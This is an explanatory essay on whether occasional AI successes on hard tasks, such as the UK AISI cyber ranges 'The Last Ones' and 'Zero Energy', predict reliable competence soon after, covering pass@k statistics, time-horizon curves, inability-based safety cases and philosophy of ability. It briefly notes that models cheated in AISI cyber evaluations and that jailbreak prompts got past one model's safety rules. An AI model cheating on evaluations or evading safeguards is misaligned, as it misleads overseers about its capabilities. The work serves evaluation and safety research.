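# Do rare AI successes on hard tasks predict reliable competence soon after?

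## What the claim says and why it matters

Developers and governments measure what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and counting how often it succeeds. On hard tasks, a model often succeeds only once in twenty or a hundred tries. Some researchers take such a rare success as a sign that a model one or two releases later will do the same task reliably. But a rare success could also come from luck, a leaked answer, or a skill that stays unreliable for years. The difference matters most for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, because developers decide how heavily to guard a model partly based on what it failed to do in tests.

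Models went from failure to success very differently on two tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Both tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model must take over without human help. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, was the first to finish a range named "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By mid-May, a later saved version of the model had finished it in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

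"Zero Energy" is a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it, while the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, finished it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. A setup error had placed both Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended, and the range had no human defenders, so these results describe a test rather than a break-in at a real company. Success on The Last Ones passed visibly through intermediate values, whereas on Zero Energy AISI tested no model that succeeded only some of the time.

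### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest form of the claim, which we can call the eventual claim, is that a rare success means the ability will become reliable at some point. This is hard to refute, since a later model may master any task that current models still fail. It is also of limited use to anyone who has to make a decision this year.

The near-term claim adds that reliability will follow within one or two model generations. That time frame makes the claim testable and lets safety teams plan around it. If the claim is right and a model completes a dangerous task on 5 percent of attempts today, a safety team should prepare now for a successor that succeeds on most attempts.

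Another claim, which one can call the all-clear, is that an ability is not imminent if no model has yet managed even a rare success. This does not follow from the near-term claim, although people often treat it as the other side of that claim. The eventual and near-term claims concern only what happens after a rare success, so they leave open what happens to tasks on which nobody has seen one. Similarly, even if a cough always turned into pneumonia within a week, a patient without a cough could still come down with pneumonia.

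A lack of successes in testing rules out reliable competence soon only if every ability goes through a period of rare success, that period lasts longer than the gap between rounds of testing, and testers notice it. Each of these conditions can fail. A new model may go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding in a single release. Testers may run too few attempts to see a rare success. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers may also give the model too little time and too few tools to show what it can do.

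Sometimes the right test does not exist yet. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute said, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the range cannot have reassured anyone in advance, because nobody had those results before the Astra models succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

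There was some warning. In July GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones and came close to completing the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Strong results on an easier, related task are a hint about a harder one, so it is safer to consider them before giving an all-clear than to rely on a single score of zero. The jump on Zero Energy also does not seem typical. The security company Irregular ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own test, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved and neither model solved any in the top tier.

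### Why safety decisions lean on the all-clear

A developer that wants to release a model without heavy safeguards needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The term comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The simplest kind is an inability argument, that nobody can use the model for a dangerous task because the model cannot do it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make this argument for cyberattacks.

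According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), conclusions about safety often rely on two premises. The first is that a model which does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see precursors before the dangerous capability arrives. The first premise covers the current model, and the second covers its successors, for which the developer has no results yet.

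Neither premise is new, and both have been questioned. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, lists as one limit of such tests that models sometimes have capabilities nobody has noticed, and concludes that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient. AISI considers an inability argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but holds that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level at which stronger safeguards become necessary. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that results approach that level gradually enough for someone to notice.

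Bukkapatnam and Karuturi raise the statistical objection in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* They argue that current practice easily produces evidence that a model can do something, but rarely produces rigorous evidence that it cannot do it at a rate that matters for policy. One verified success shows that success is possible, but a run of failures only puts an upper bound on the success rate, and that bound is high when there are few attempts.

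*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of a different gap, in which evaluators have good tests up to some level of danger and poor ones above it. When the chance of detecting a danger drops to 0.1 beyond that level, their estimate of the system's capability falls further and further behind the truth. In one of the two scenarios, when the system crosses the danger threshold, they either miss it or notice late.

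The two possible errors are also not equally harmful. If a rare success leads nowhere, the developer has paid for safeguards it did not need. If a model is wrongly judged safe, people already have access to a dangerous model. In February 2025 the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that inability arguments would fail over the following year, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported. He expected that models would be able to take the dangerous actions by then.

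### Items, attempts and success rates

An item is one task or question in a test, and an attempt is one independent run of a model on one item. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either on a single item or across a whole test. A 5 percent score on a hundred items may come from five items that the model always solves or from a hundred that it solves one time in twenty. A rare success is a verified success on a task that the model fails on most attempts, with a success rate of roughly 1 to 20 percent. Reliable competence means success on at least 80 percent of attempts at tasks of the same kind. Claude Mythos Preview's results on The Last Ones, 3 of 10 and 6 of 10, were both too high to count as rare and too low to count as reliable.

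Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 5 percent, pass@10 is about 40 percent and pass@100 is over 99 percent. The same model is therefore very unlikely to succeed for someone who needs the task done in one attempt, but nearly certain to succeed for someone who can try a hundred times and recognise a success. An attacker can sometimes retry like this, but a hospital that wants a diagnosis cannot.

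All these rates depend on elicitation, which means getting a fixed model to perform its best through prompts, tools, larger budgets or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated tries. Budgets are usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In its regular cyber tests, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it allows up to 100 million tokens in the ranges and expects performance would still improve beyond that. A success rate of zero is therefore specific to the budget and scaffold used in the test.

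A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 software tasks, timed skilled people on most of them, ran each model about eight times on each task, and fitted a curve of success rate against task length. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent time horizon of about 110 minutes, so it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, so a model that sometimes completes a long task may be unreliable on a much shorter one.

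### How long a generation lasts

The near-term claim is stated in model generations, the steps from one of a developer's flagship releases to the next, and these vary widely in length. OpenAI released GPT-2 in February 2019, GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the first step took about 16 months and the second almost three years. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi, and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. "Within two generations" therefore meant about four years counting from GPT-2 and about four months counting from GPT-5.6 Sol.

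Version names are also a poor measure of progress, because each company decides what to call a new flagship and a model can improve under one name. Claude Mythos Preview went from 3 to 6 completions in ten attempts between two checkpoints, without a new release. AISI concluded that its estimate of what the best systems can do can change with later iterations of the same model.

The curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how much progress a generation would have to contain. Written in terms of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), it is

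odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At 5 percent the odds are 1 to 19, and at 80 percent they are 4 to 1, so a model that moves from the one to the other on tasks of a fixed length has to multiply its odds by 76. If the 80 percent horizon is four times shorter than the 50 percent horizon, β equals 1 and h has to grow 76-fold. If it is six times shorter, β is about 0.77 and h has to grow about 270-fold. That is six to eight doublings.

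Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. A success rate would take three and a half to five years to rise from 5 to 80 percent at the seven-month pace, and two to three years at the 4.2-month pace. Either is consistent with "one or two generations" if a generation lasts as long as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If a generation lasts two months, the rise would take more than a dozen generations.

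One government figure fits this slower picture. In two years, models went from completing hour-long software tasks less than 5 percent of the time to more than 40 percent, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. That is a large gain, but the new rate is still only about half of the 80 percent bar.

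Zero Energy did not follow this timetable. One reason may be that the fitted curve pools many tasks of the same length, some better suited to a model than others, so the average success rate rises slowly as models come to solve them one after another. Success on a single item can go from rare to reliable much faster. The arithmetic also assumes that β stays the same from model to model, which it need not. The near-term claim can therefore be true of particular items and false of a whole class of tasks over the same months, so anyone who states it has to specify which they mean and how many months they assume a generation lasts.

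### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence settles all of these claims. Probability theory can establish what a low score may consist of and what a run of failures rules out, but it gives no forecast. Work on the concept of a capability bears on whether a model that succeeds occasionally has the ability at all. Checks on individual successes can separate skill from luck, leaked answers and cheating, which AISI found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Experiments that train models of increasing size can show whether an ability grows smoothly or jumps, and statistical extrapolation can estimate success rates too small to observe directly. Elicitation experiments hold the model fixed and vary everything around it, so they can show how much of the gap to reliability can be closed without a new model. The histories of benchmarks (standard public tests) give actual lead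 times, the months between a first verified success and reliable competence, though mainly for tasks that are easy to grade. Government cyber tests run successive models on the same few items under known budgets. Tasks on which occasional success never became dependable provide counterexamples, and old forecasts can show whether people who saw scores near zero foresaw what came next. The decisions of developers and governments can show which version of the claim they act on.

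## What a 5 percent score can be made of

Suppose a model attempts each of 100 items once and solves five. Our expectations for the next model should depend on how the first model's chance of success varies across the items.

### Three tests with the same score

At one extreme, the model always solves the same five items on a 100-item test and never solves the other 95, so its pass@k stays at 5 percent for any k. It is reliable at five tasks and has no rare successes. Its results therefore give no information about when a later model will solve any of the others.

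The other extreme is an even test, where p is 5 percent on each of the hundred items and pass@20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Whatever makes the next model better at one item may well make it better at the others too. The near-term claim is most plausible here because the whole score can rise at once.

Most real tests should fall somewhere between. Statisticians often describe such a spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α / (α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 1.9 the mean is 5 percent, but the item rates are very unequal. About 69 of every 100 items have a success rate below 1 percent, 23 lie between 1 and 20 percent, 8 lie between 20 and 80 percent, and fewer than one is above 80 percent. On this skewed test, pass@k depends on the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that all k attempts fail, over the whole distribution.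 The integral reduces to a product:

1 − pass@k = (1.9 / 2) × (2.9 / 3) × … × ((k + 0.9) / (k + 1))

Each factor is the chance of failing one more attempt when all earlier attempts have failed. It starts at 95 percent and rises gradually, because each failure is further evidence that the item is hard. If the model has failed an item 19 times, its twentieth attempt has less than half a percent chance of success. Multiplying the first 20 factors gives 76.5 percent, so pass@20 is about 23.5 percent.

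| Test | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass@100 | Score after multiplying the odds on every item by 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Skewed, Beta(0.1, 1.9) | 5% | 23.5% | 34.5% | about 29% |
| Even | 5% | 64% | 99.4% | 80% |

The last column shows the scores of a hypothetical later model whose odds of success are 76 times higher on every item, enough to lift a single item from 5 to 80 percent. The score on the even test therefore rises to 80 percent. The score on the skewed test reaches only 29 percent, because most items started so far below 5 percent that the model still rarely or never solves them. The score on the all-or-nothing test does not change, because multiplying odds of zero by 76 still gives zero.

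Extra attempts help most when every task has the same success rate, so among tests with a 5 percent average, the even test has the highest pass@20 and the all-or-nothing test has the lowest. Someone who knows only the score can conclude that pass@20 is between 5 and 64 percent.

Published scores often don't show how reliably a model completes each task. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of 108 long computer tasks, reports completion rates from 4.6 to 14.0 percent for the models it analysed. The lowest rate is five tasks. Each model made a single run, so we can't tell whether the lowest-scoring model would complete the same five again. All of the models made partial progress on at least half of the tasks, which suggests that they had some chance of completing many of the tasks they failed, but partial credit doesn't measure how often they would succeed.

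### How real success rates are spread

The best evidence comes from running the same model on the same items many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each mathematics or programming problem up to 10,000 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If every problem had had the same success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86 percent of them. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a larger model went from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250, while equal success rates would have produced a score of practically 100 percent. The Pythia models, another small family, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000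 attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that these curves often follow a power law, meaning that the formula raises the number of attempts to a fixed exponent. This was puzzling because the chance of repeated failure on any single item shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle. It confirmed the exponential pattern for individual items, using 128 mathematics problems and 159 prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from a cluster of items with success rates close to zero. As the model succeeds on the easier items, the remaining failures come increasingly from this cluster.

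They also proved that the exponent depends on how the item rates are distributed just above zero. For a Beta distribution it equals α. In the skewed test α is 0.1, so halving the share of unsolved items takes about a thousand times as many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data that supports the explanation. Every prompt got past its safety rules within the attempt budget, so there was no cluster near zero, and its success rate rose faster than any power law. These fits need many attempts per item. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a power law fitted to few attempts can settle on a temporary slope, which is one of several problems in estimating rates too small to observe.

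Brown and colleagues found that, within a model family, the pass@k curves of different models had nearly the same shape but were shifted sideways, so one attempt by a better model was worth some fixed number of attempts by a worse one. If this also held from one release to the next, and one attempt by the new model were worth twenty by the old one, the new model's score would be the old model's pass@20. That is 5, 23.5 or 64 percent, depending on how the old model's successes are spread across tasks. Extending the pattern from small models on mathematics and programming to flagship releases is speculative, but the example shows why pass@k is more useful than the score itself.

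More recent tests of agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, show a U-shaped spread of success rates, with many tasks near 0 percent, many near 100 percent and fewer in between. In *CWE-bench* (2026), agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks to repair security weaknesses in software. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks, failed all four at 68, and had mixed results on the other 44. Claude Opus 5.5 had almost the same average score but mixed results on 66 tasks, so retries helped it more.

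METR's tasks show signs of the same pattern. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) lists the six of its 34 public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not solve every time. The model solved one of the six 50 percent of the time, two 25 percent of the time and three never. Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, solved one of those last three 83 percent of the time, another every time and the third never. The sample is small, and public tasks may differ from the private ones.

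A U shape is likely if items differ widely in difficulty and a model's success rate falls steeply as difficulty rises. Most items are then far above or far below the model's level, and only a few are near it. Models also seem to find largely the same items difficult. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks different models could complete, so the items on which one model sometimes succeeds are good candidates for the next model's gains.

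*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) separates difficulty from luck by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task, using large collections of runs. In one collection, with 17 models and about three attempts at each task, 42 percent of runs succeeded. If every pairing of model and task had had that success rate, about 73 percent of pairings would have shown both successes and failures, but only 22 percent did. Roughly 70 percent of the variation in outcomes was between pairings, and most of that came from differences between tasks rather than between models.

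Luck still mattered in two other collections, which had ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. Some attempts succeeded and others failed on 41 percent of tasks in one collection and 35 percent in the other. The researchers also tested whether the outcome of a run can be predicted early. Across a whole collection, a predictor that used only each task's known failure rate ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 94.5 percent of the time, but it did no better than chance when the two runs were of the same task. Predictors that saw the first few steps of a run did little better on that comparison. The difference between a lucky and an unlucky attempt at the same task is therefore hard to see until late in the run.

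Models with the same average score can differ in how consistently they solve tasks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 both solved an average of 34.72 percent of tasks per attempt. GLM-5.2 solved 22.22 percent of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 15.28 percent for Kimi-K3, but Kimi-K3 solved more tasks at least once.

These tests are imperfect stand-ins for a score of 5 percent, since most of the average scores are much higher. The nearest case is a small coding model in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), which succeeded on about 20 percent of runs. It never solved 83 of 128 tasks in eight runs each. Some of those tasks may still have been solvable, because a task with a 10 percent success rate has a 43 percent chance of going unsolved in eight runs. Slightly altered versions of the agent then made 664 more runs on the 83 tasks and succeeded in 10,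 or 1.5 percent. Most of the unsolved tasks must therefore have had success rates well below 10 percent, which looks more like the skewed test than the even one.

### Equal steps in log-odds

Forecasting from a spread also requires a model of how success rates change. The simplest is logistic, which assumes that each model generation adds the same amount to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. If one generation raised a score from 1 to 5 percent, the odds rose from 1:99 to 1:19, which adds 1.65 to the log-odds. Going from 5 to 95 percent adds 5.89, so it would take about 3.6 more generations. The next four generations would score 22, 59, 88 and 97 percent. Steady progress in log-odds can therefore look like a long period of low scores followed by a rapid rise.

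Reaching 80 percent takes about 2.6 generations in this example, or 16 months if a generation lasts six months, so the near-term claim narrowly fails. It would hold if each generation multiplied the odds of success by at least 8.7, the square root of 76. For a model that scores 5 percent, this would mean that its predecessor scored 0.6 percent or less. A 5 percent score is therefore a stronger sign of reliable competence soon after if the previous model failed almost every time than if scores had climbed slowly, provided that the two models came out one generation apart.

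Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives the logistic model some support. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, applied it to AI benchmarks, writing the log-odds of success on an item as

log-odds = a × (θ − b)

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The fitted difficulties rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need for a task, with an R² of 0.81, meaning that the line accounted for 81 percent of the variation. If the length of task that models can handle grows exponentially over time, θ then grows steadily, and so do the log-odds on each item.

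But the parameter a varies from item to item, so the same gain in ability raises the odds of success much more on some items than on others. The steady rise also applies to single items, not to the average over a test. On the skewed test, a generation that multiplied the odds on every item by 5.2 would raise the score from 5 to about 12 percent, not to 22. A forecast for an item also needs an estimate of its difficulty, which is unreliable when no model has solved it. Liu and colleagues left such items out of one of their benchmarks for this reason. They also counted a model as successful on METR's tasks only if it succeeded on at least half of its attempts, which discards the information that a rare success provides.

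Small scores also make the size of the step uncertain. On a 100-item test with one attempt per item, a score of 1 percent is a single solved item. The climb from 5 to 95 percent takes 2.5 generations if the older model's true success rate was half a percent, 3.6 if it was 1 percent, and 6.2 if it was 2 percent.

### A constant failure rate per minute

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a different model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

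success rate = 2^(−t / h)

with t and h as in METR's curve. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

When a model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, the task is about 4.3 times as long as the model's time horizon, since 2 to the power of 4.3 is about 20. The horizon must double about 2.1 times for the success rate to reach 50 percent. To reach 95 percent, it must grow to about 13.5 times the length of the task, which takes 5.9 doublings from the start. If the horizon doubles every four months, the model reaches 50 percent after about 8 months, reliable competence (80 percent) after about 15, and 95 percent after about 23.

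Ord has since given up the constant rate, persuaded by another analyst's refit of METR's data, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The refit used the Weibull distribution, which has an extra shape parameter, k. A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a lower k means that the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and k changed little as models improved. For people it was about 0.37.

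With k at 0.6, each lead time in doublings is divided by 0.6, which makes it two thirds longer. METR's curve, in the form introduced earlier with β equal to 1, gives similar figures.

| Model of success against task length | 5% to 50% | 5% to 80% | 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 2.1 doublings (8 months) | 3.7 doublings (15 months) | 5.9 doublings (23 months) |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 3.5 doublings (14 months) | 6.2 doublings (25 months) | 9.8 doublings (39 months) |
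| METR's logistic curve, β = 1 | 4.2 doublings (17 months) | 6.2 doublings (25 months) | 8.5 doublings (34 months) |

The figures in months assume a four-month doubling time. With the older doubling time of seven months, they are 75 percent longer. The lower two rows agree at 80 percent reliability but diverge above it. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99 percent time horizon at one twentieth of what the logistic curve gives, and it is unclear from the data which curve is right.

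All three curves have a deeper ambiguity because each describes an average over tasks of a given length. A success rate of 5 percent on day-long tasks may mean that every task has many steps, each with a small risk of a slip. It may also mean that 95 percent of the tasks contain some step that the model cannot do at all. Both explanations produce the same curve, but under the second, a task goes from 0 to 100 percent success once a later model learns the missing step. Kwa and colleagues observed that tasks of the same human length vary widely in difficulty for models, so the second explanation must be at least partly true. The lead times above may therefore be badly wrong for any one task.

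### Failures that length does not explain

Under the logistic model and both of Ord's curves, success approaches certainty as tasks get shorter or models get stronger. Real models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and progress on longer tasks may not remove this error floor. If one attempt in ten fails for reasons unrelated to task length, a model can't reach a 95 percent success rate however long its time horizon, though it can still reach 80 percent.

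Even a few such failures can distort the fitted curve. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50 percent time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours, because the curve became steeper. By the logistic formula, the lead time from 5 to 80 percent shrinks from about eleven doublings to fewer than seven, even though no results changed on the longer, harder tasks. METR also tried capping success at 99.5 percent, based on how often people fail trivial tasks, and found that reasonable alternatives to its standard curve lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent.

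Rare successes on long tasks can also make a model appear less reliable on short ones. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of its measure, pointed out that a curve with two parameters cannot fit high and low success rates separately. If a model starts to succeed occasionally on very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the estimate of its 80 percent horizon can fall. Estimating a 99 percent horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them flawed, and no such test exists.

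The assumption of steady growth is also open to doubt. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refits METR's results under several assumptions about how ability grows. With linear growth, models reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in September 2028 on average, and with quadratic growth they do so in November 2027. If growth levels off, they almost never reach that rate. METR's task suite cannot currently show which assumption is right, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

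Time horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a test based on paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a model's success rate and a job's price, which should roughly track its length. The software data do not support applying the four-month doubling time to laboratory work or fraud.

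### Running the test twice

Probability theory cannot supply a growth rate, but it does show that the first thing to measure is how success rates are spread across items. The growth rate depends on this spread, which a single score does not show. Running the same test again reveals much of it. On the all-or-nothing test, the model solves the same five items again. On the even test, each of the five has only a 5 percent chance of being solved again, so usually none are. On the skewed test, that chance is 37 percent, so about two of the five are solved again.

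The second run gives much less information about the 95 items the model failed. An item with a 1 percent success rate has an 82 percent chance of failing twenty times in a row, and more than two thirds of the items on the skewed test have even lower rates. Twenty attempts therefore cannot distinguish items that a slightly better model would start to solve from items it would still never solve.

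## Whether a model that succeeds occasionally has the capability

Testers can measure how often a model solves an item by running it repeatedly, but they may still disagree about what the model can do. If it succeeds on 1 attempt in 50, one tester may report that it has the capability and another that it got lucky. Philosophers have long argued about the same question for people, and some have recently extended their theories to machines.

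### The darts player who hits the bullseye once

In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. Kenny denied that the man has the ability to hit the bullseye. He was arguing against the theory that "she can do it" means "it is possible that she does it", given certain facts about her and her situation. In many logics of possibility, whatever actually happens is possible, so the theory would imply that one lucky throw proves the ability.

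The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that a defender of the theory could switch to a weaker logic, in which "did" no longer implies "can". Kenny had another example that this change does not solve. Someone can pick a card that is either red or black from a face-down pack, but cannot pick a red card on request, or a black one. Even the weakest standard logic implies that if it is possible to pick a red or black card, then it is possible to pick a red one or possible to pick a black one. Some philosophers have kept the link between ability and possibility by requiring success across a set of nearby situations, which amounts to building reliability into the definition.

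A rival theory, the conditional analysis, is that a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. This gives the right result for the darts player, who would almost certainly miss if he tried again. But a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely had the ability to make it. The theory also wrongly implies that a man with a phobia of red sweets can take one, because he would if he tried, even though he cannot bring himself to try.

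*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) proposes that a person can bring about a result if some action is practically available to her that would bring it about if she tried it. In one of the paper's cases, Lizzie may press one of a hundred buttons, exactly one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, but she doesn't know which one wins, so it is not clearly true that she can win. A language model that gives the right answer once in a hundred samples, with no way to tell which sample is right, is in a similar position. For general abilities, as opposed to an ability on one occasion, the paper requires success in a suitable proportion of normal circumstances. Romy Jaster similarly requires success in a "sufficiently high proportion" of the situations in which the person intends to do the thing. Neither proposal sets a number, so neither gives a reason to draw the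 line at 50 or 80 percent.

Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the view that someone can be able to hit a target even if they would hit it only by luck. Suppose that Susie, a small child, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws and will throw at three o'clock. If ability required control, we should be certain that she won't be able to hit it. He argues that most people would instead put the chance that she will be able to hit it at 0.1 percent, the same as her chance of success if she tries. He bases this on his own judgment and some informal polling. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, similarly observes that after a lucky bullseye, it seems wrong to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw.

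Even so, Mandelkern accepts that a single accidental bullseye does not show that Susie can hit bullseyes in general. Schwarz argues in *Ability and Possibility* that "able" is ambiguous, and that accidental success is enough on one reading but not on the other. Testers want to know what a model will do next time, so they make general claims. For those claims, Kenny's example shows that one success does not establish ability, even if, as some philosophers think, he was wrong about the single throw.

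Barbara Vetter instead treats an ability as a potentiality, a basic property of the person rather than a fact about other possible situations. On her view potentialities obey the ordinary logic of possibility, so a lucky throw does reveal a potentiality, and she needs another way to explain what the darts player lacks. Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, suggest that abilities are set apart by adaptivity, a feature of how people exercise them and not only of whether they succeed. If so, a tester can learn something from a single run. A model that changes its approach when something goes wrong, and then finishes, looks more skilled than one that finishes because nothing went wrong.

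### What counts as trying for a language model

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted the conditional analysis to language models. On their account, a model can do something if there is some set of background conditions, including the prompt, sampling settings and scaffold, in which it reliably succeeds across a range of cases when it "tries".

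They illustrate the need for reliability with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any given text, including a correct proof or a working program, but nobody would call it capable of mathematics.

A model can try to do a task without having intentions. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation for it is that it was directed at the task. Harding and Sharadin propose testing this by changing the input. The output should change if the change matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. A model that is adding will answer 57 when asked for 23 + 34, give a different answer for 24 + 34, and still answer 57 if the question says "plus" instead of "+". If the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, it will get 23 + 34 right without adding anything.

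The test suits short answers better than long agent runs, which differ from one attempt to the next even when the input is identical. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that it doesn't work for some tasks, such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. They suggest that researchers may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings to find out what it was doing.

Their account can give several verdicts on a model that succeeded on 1 attempt in 50:

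- If all 50 attempts were genuine tries, the model succeeded on 2 percent of them and does not have the capability under those conditions.
- If the model refused 48 times, tried twice and succeeded once, its success rate when trying is 50 percent. Two tries are too few to show much.
- If the one success was a memorised answer, it wasn't a try. The tester should discard it, which leaves no successes in 49.

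Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous tasks. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly makes a model less likely to try something harmful, not less likely to succeed when it tries. They also consider a model whose training worked so well that no prompt could get it to try. Like the man with the phobia, it might succeed if it tried, but it never will try, and it seems wrong to say that it has the ability. As a possible solution, they borrow the idea of practically available actions and measure how available an action is by how likely the model is to take it.

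The definition leaves a loophole because it requires only that the model succeed under some background conditions, and these include the random seed, the number that fixes which tokens the model samples. A tester could pick the seed that produced the one success in 50 attempts and get the same success every time. The requirement to succeed across a range of cases closes this loophole, since a seed that was lucky on one item won't help with the next.

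Retries are harder to exclude. Even a model with a 2 percent success rate becomes a reliable system if it gets enough attempts and a program recognises the correct answers. Harding and Sharadin usually count such software as part of the background conditions, but they suggest that adding a sufficiently complex scaffold creates a new model. Here it seems natural to say that the system has the capability but the model does not, especially if most of the difficulty is in checking answers.

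The bar for reliability also depends on what is at stake. For harmful capabilities such as producing hate speech, they note, we may be concerned if the model succeeds in any situation. A 2 percent success rate could therefore matter, whether or not we say the model has the capability.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in poor light. His mistakes are failures of performance and don't show that he lacks the skill.

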